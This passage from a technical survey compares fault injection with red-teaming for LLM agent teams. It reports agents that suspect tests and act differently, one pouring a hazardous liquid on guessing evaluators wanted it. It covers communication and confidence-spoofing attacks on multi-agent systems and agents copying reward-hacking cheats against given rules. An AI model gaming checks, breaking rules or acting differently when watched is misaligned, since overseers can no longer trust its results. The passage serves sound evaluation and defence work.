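An injected fault could reveal to an agent that it is being tested, and the agent may then behave differently. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, classifies this kind of suspicion in the agents' reasoning. Some agents attributed an odd message or timestamp to whoever had built the scenario. An agent that dismisses an injected fault in this way is not responding to the fault as it would in service.

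*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, provides the strongest sign that models behave differently when they suspect a test. In hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, it appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single exchanges and 6% of longer episodes in which it controlled a robot. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes with such suspicion and 39% of those without. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they appeared to suspect a test. This is only a correlation, and the most obviously dangerous scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. Suspicion does not always lead to caution. In one episode, the model guessed that it was in a simulated evaluation, decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

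Testers can remove some of the clues. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), early agents inferred from placeholder names and sensor labels that their crew was simulated. One read files outside its workspace, found an attack labelled as test material and refused it. The researchers replaced the names and made the clock advance slightly with each tool call. After these changes, the agents' reports contained words such as "simulation" in only 3 of 672 episodes, and none of the three agents claimed to be in a simulation. However, an agent can suspect a simulation without reporting it. A correction can also become a new clue. Agents in *Trilemma* recognised their environment as simulated mostly because its clock advanced with each tool call.

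These studies concern attacks, hazards and conflicts of duty. No published experiment appears to have measured whether a model handles an ordinary injected fault differently when it suspects a test. Suspicion could make the measured coverage too high, if it leads the agent to look up a reservation it otherwise wouldn't check, or too low, if the agent takes the false reply for a quirk of the scenario and ignores it. Matched clean runs would not correct for this if the fault itself caused the suspicion.

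A tester could measure the effect by running the same faults with and without an obvious clue that the run is a test, such as a customer called "Test User", then repeating both versions without faults. The tester also needs to check whether the injector adds clues of its own. MCP-Injector marks its altered replies with a header so that logging software can distinguish them from real failures. If an agent framework passed this header on to the model, the header would reveal every injected fault.

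## How fault injection differs from adversarial red-teaming

Fault injection imitates accidental faults, which occur whether or not the system is weak against them, while red-teaming imitates an attacker who looks for weaknesses. Both kinds of tester may send an agent exactly the same message, but they choose it for different reasons, and their results mean different things.

| | Fault injection | Red-teaming |
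|---|---|---|
| Choice of input | From a list of faults expected in service | By searching for whatever does most harm |
| Relation between faults | Usually assumed independent | An attacker can combine, time and repeat them |
| Measure | Failure probability of each fault, weighted by its frequency | Highest failure probability found within the attacker's means |
| Meaning of a pass | Failures from the listed faults are probably rarer than a calculable limit | This search found no attack that worked |

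### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish corruption robustness from adversarial robustness in image classifiers. They define corruption robustness as average accuracy on images with defects such as snow or blur, weighted by how common each defect is. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy under any small change, including changes tailored to the particular classifier.

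The same distinction applies to messages. Suppose fault $i$ affects a share $f_i$ of exchanges and causes a failure with probability $q_i$, which is one minus the coverage. If no two faults coincide, the expected number of failures per exchange is

$$\sum_i f_i q_i.$$

A red team instead tries to find

$$\max_{m \in M} q(m),$$

the largest failure probability among all the messages $M$ that the attacker has the means to send. Frequency drops out because the attacker decides when to send the message.

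Suppose an agent sometimes receives a partial reply and, much more rarely, a fluent reply with a wrong value. These figures are invented:

| | Partial reply | Fluent wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 100 exchanges | 1 in 10,000 exchanges |
| Chance of causing a failure | 40% | 90% |
| Accidental failures per million exchanges | 4,000 | 90 |

Partial replies cause 98% of the accidental failures, but an attacker who can send either message will choose the wrong value. The developer's priorities therefore depend on whether the threat is accidents or attacks. Halving the failure probability for partial replies prevents 2,000 accidents per million exchanges but does not reduce the attacker's chance of success. Making the agent immune to wrong values prevents only 90 accidents, but it reduces the attacker's chance of success from 90% to 40%, the rate for an attacker who switches to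 partial replies.

Attackers would cause more failures than accidents do if they tampered with more than about one exchange in 220. Even at a much lower rate, they could do more damage than accidents by picking the exchanges where a failure would do the most harm.

A system can become more robust to common disturbances and still be vulnerable to deliberate attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against attacks on image classifiers, which attackers had already learned to bypass, still made the classifiers much more robust to common disturbances. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work proving that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack.

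### Independence and the meaning of a pass

Suppose a team receives the same evidence by two routes, and each route corrupts it once in 100 exchanges. If the faults are independent, both copies are wrong once in 10,000 exchanges. An attacker who controls both routes can corrupt both copies every time. Accidental faults can also occur together, for example when both routes use the same faulty software, so a tester should check whether faults are independent even if an attack is unlikely.

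Repetition also helps an attacker. If each partial reply has an independent 40% chance of causing a failure, at least one of five attempts will succeed 92% of the time. A real attacker may do better by learning from each attempt.

After 300 independent injections without a failure, a tester can put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure probability for that kind of fault. A red team whose 300 attacks all fail cannot make the same calculation, because the next attacker's message is not a random draw from the 300 already tried. A successful attack is much more informative because it proves that the weakness exists, and its measured success rate estimates the least that a determined attacker could achieve.

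The outcome also depends on how the red team searches. *AutoPI* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. It points out that a test can overstate robustness if it omits a whole technique, even if it searches well within the others. In its experiments, a search that only refined earlier successes succeeded more often than one that only explored new approaches (45.5% against 40.0%), but found fewer than a third as many distinct vulnerabilities.

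*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a claim of robustness has to state what the attacker knows and can do. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) says that red-teaming often lacks standard scoring and repeatable comparisons, which makes it hard to tell whether a new version of an agent is safer. A fixed set of injected faults makes versions easy to compare, but it can reward developers for fixing only the faults in the set.

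### The same message by accident or by design

Suppose an agent that pays bills should receive the message "invoice not approved", but a software bug or an attacker removes the word "not". If everything else the agent has read is the same in both cases, it is equally likely to pay. A tester can measure that probability once and use it to calculate both the risk from bugs and the risk from attacks.

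A bug drops the word from whichever invoice comes next, while an attacker chooses an invoice that pays the attacker. Fixing the bug stops those errors, but an attacker who is blocked looks for another way in.

Protection against accidental faults may not work against attacks, and vice versa. A checksum detects most accidental changes, but an attacker who can rewrite the message may be able to recalculate the checksum. A digital signature stops an attacker who lacks the sender's key, but it doesn't help if the sending agent misread an invoice and signed the wrong information. A test of how an agent responds to an altered message can serve both fault injection and red-teaming, but a test of the protection around the agent has to specify who or what altered the message.

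### Faulty agents that are persuasive

An agent can be wrong and convincing without any attacker, and its wording may affect the outcome more than the size of its mistake. Huang and colleagues describe their faulty agents as clumsy or even malicious. They inserted errors into agents' messages, replacing 20% of the lines by default, and rewrote agents' instructions to tell them to make mistakes that the other agents were unlikely to notice. The faults harmed teams least when several agents worked on the same problem.

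With GPT-3.5 agents, the two methods lowered average performance by similar amounts, 12.1 and 11.4 points. With GPT-4o agents, inserted errors lowered it by 11.3 points and rewritten instructions by 18.2. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to GPT-4o being better at following the instruction to hide its mistakes. Rewriting the instructions is thus close to red-teaming, although nobody searched for the most harmful error.

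In three of the six teams, performance rose when the share of wrong lines in a faulty message increased from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Some results were better than with no injected errors, because an agent asked to correct an injected error sometimes corrected an older one too. An estimate of the harm from accidental faults has to include these benefits, whereas an attacker would avoid the errors that help. A short remark claiming that a bug had been fixed could lead all six teams to accept code that was still wrong.

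He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, studied a deliberate attacker who could read and change the messages sent to one agent in a team. The attacker knew the team's task but not how the team was organised or which models it used. A language model wrote the altered messages and adapted them to the team's responses. The attacker aimed to make the team either refuse its task or produce a particular unwanted output.

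The attack succeeded in more than 40% of cases in every main test and in more than 70% in most of them. Persuasive wording made a large difference. In one team, the success rate rose from 19.5% to 27.1% and then 40.7% as the researchers gave the attacking model more apparent expertise, better evidence and a firmer tone. The agents used GPT-4o, so newer models may resist the attack better.

The choice of victim mattered too. The software team ChatDev gave the following results on one set of programming problems:

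| Agent whose messages the attacker changed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Chief product officer | 0% |
| Chief executive | 0% |
| Chief technology officer | 52.7% |
| Programmer | 60.1% |

If an altered message of this kind were equally likely to reach any of the four agents, it would succeed 28% of the time on average, which is the appropriate figure for a random fault. An attacker who has tried all four and can choose among them will pick the programmer, so the appropriate figure for that attacker is the maximum success rate, 60%.

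Both studies found that a simple chain of agents was often the weakest arrangement, but the attack results depended on the attacker's goal. In AutoGen teams answering biology questions, the attacker produced a chosen wrong output in 93% of cases in a chain and in 44% where all the agents could talk to one another, which helped them detect the false answer. Open discussion gave almost no protection when the attacker only wanted the team to refuse to answer, with success rates of 96% in a chain and 95% with open discussion.

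A persuasive agent therefore belongs in a fault-injection test if its messages resemble mistakes that agents make in normal use. If the tester has tuned the wording to make it more persuasive, the result is closer to a worst case, even if the agent's instructions never mention an attack. Huang and colleagues tested two remedies together, letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector that corrected messages. These raised one team's score from 43.3% to 75.0%, compared with 76.2% without a fault. But they did not then rewrite the errors to get past the inspector, as an attacker would, so the result does not show how well the remedies would work against an attack.

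### Byzantine agents without an attacker

The classical theory of Byzantine faults assumes that a faulty component can behave in any way, so a design that meets the theory's conditions tolerates both a cracked diode and a saboteur. This holds only if the designer assumes the same worst case.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that teams of seven language-model agents could reach correct answers even when six of them were malicious. The classical limit is fewer than one third of the agents. But the "malicious" agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly. In one test with school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini played the honest agent and GPT-3.5-turbo played the other six. In the fully connected team, 62.9% of the agents' answers were correct before they communicated. The honest agent gave one in seven of the answers, so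 it could have supplied at most 14.3 percentage points of that, and the other six must have been right at least 57% of the time.

The researchers chose ten questions per task to separate the stronger model from the weaker one. Their results may offer some evidence about teams with several weak members, but they do not show that language models can exceed the classical limit, which applies to components that may do anything.

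Zheng and his co-authors also proposed a voting method that gives more weight to confident agents. One version asks each agent to state its confidence, and another estimates confidence from the model's internal activations. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with an agent that gave wrong answers and always reported full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with all seven agents connected, the accuracy of the four strongest agents fell from 85% to 17%. By falsely reporting full confidence, one agent did more damage than six honest but weaker agents had done in the original experiments. The version that uses internal activations would not rely on stated confidence, but it needs access to every agent's model, which an attacker has no reason to grant.

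Instead of relying on stated confidence, Lee and colleagues had each agent score the others' answers, discard some of the lowest-scoring ones and then revise its own. In the same test, the strongest agents' accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%. However, the researchers tried only one kind of hostile behaviour, and their method ignores false confidence by design. An attacker would instead write wrong answers that score well, and the results on persuasive wording suggest this could work.

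Tests with hostile agents also need a baseline without them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of small Qwen models to settle on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. With no Byzantine agent present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Merely telling the agents that Byzantine agents might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Real Byzantine agents reduced agreement further, usually by preventing a decision and rarely by steering the group to an invalid one. These agents were told to disrupt the group but had to send everyone the same message, so the experiment did not test the conflicting messages that make Byzantine faults especially hard to handle.

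Classical protocols also assume a fixed limit on the number of faulty members. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the number of faulty agents in a team can grow, because one compromised agent may compromise others.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad behaviour can also spread without an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which is passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. They were told not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the test or reported it.

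Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty and there was no cheat to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among single agents that saw this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

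For the later experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the record and changed one detail at a time, as in a fault-injection test, without searching for the cheat most likely to spread. The planted entry contained working code and correctly stated that it had passed the visible tests, so a check on its format, date or values would have found nothing wrong. Yet it led the agents to break a rule they had been given. A tester who counted only passed tests would have recorded an improvement, but the entry made the agents' programs less accurate because the cheating code returned a wrong answer.

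Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped agents from copying it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

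Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents also cheated without exposure to a cheater, with 14% doing so after seeing six honest teammates fail. The spread depended heavily on the task, and on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

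The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more often after seeing one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) found a different pattern with other models and other cheats. Claude Opus 4.7 copied a teammate's cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received feedback, it cheated in up to 25% of cases with the same source of examples. A ranking of models from one such test is therefore unlikely to generalize.

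Hu and colleagues' cheating began in agents that had learned it during training, with no attacker involved. They also worked out when it spreads. Suppose each agent sees $k$ earlier submissions that passed the check, and a small share $x_t$ of such submissions are cheats. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the $k$, and $u_0$ the chance that it solves the task when it sees none. The share in the next round is approximately

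$$x_{t+1} = R\,x_t, \qquad R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

About $k x_t$ of the agents see a cheat, and a fraction $\theta_1$ of those copy it. Dividing by $u_0$ gives the share of cheats among all submissions that pass. With invented values of $k = 5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.1$, an agent that solves 80% of tasks has $R = 0.625$, so a 4% share of cheats falls to 2.5%. On harder tasks, where the agent solves 40%, $R$ is 1.25 and the share grows to 5%, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

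In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, cheating increased even though the original cheater took part only in the first exchange. Comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain, which shows that persuasive messages can develop without anyone designing them.

This makes the simple sum for expected failures unreliable, because the sum treats each fault's frequency as fixed. If one agent's failure makes the next more likely, the frequency measured in the first round can be far below the frequency in the tenth. A tester has to let the team run for several rounds after the injection and measure whether the bad behaviour grows or dies out.

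### Combining the two methods

Fault injection misses harmful messages that nobody thought to list, such as the false report of full confidence. Red-teaming can miss common faults that are of little use to an attacker. In the invented example, a red team that reported only the wrong value would leave 98% of the accidental failures in place. A red team's success rate also does not measure how much good work a defence blocks. Hu and colleagues found that separate reviewing agents stopped most cheats, but even the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

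A developer can use each method to improve the other. When a red team finds a harmful message, the developer can ask whether an accident could produce it, estimate how often, and add it to the fault list with a matched clean run. The same injector can often deliver both accidental faults and attacks, as in AgentCheck, which included attacks alongside execution faults and corrupted data.

Testers can also use an attacker's search methods to look for dangerous accidents. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) does this with DriveFI, a tool that injects faults into self-driving systems. Because such a search favours harmful cases, the share of its tests that end badly does not measure how often accidents happen.

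Some failures appear only when an accidental fault and an attack occur together. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) injected random bit errors into the computations of language models and then exposed the agents to prompt injection. Among runs in which the agent still did its task correctly, the average success rate of the attacks changed by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, but some individual errors caused an agent to follow an injected instruction. Testing hardware faults alone or red-teaming on healthy hardware would miss such failures, because each method includes only one of the two conditions.
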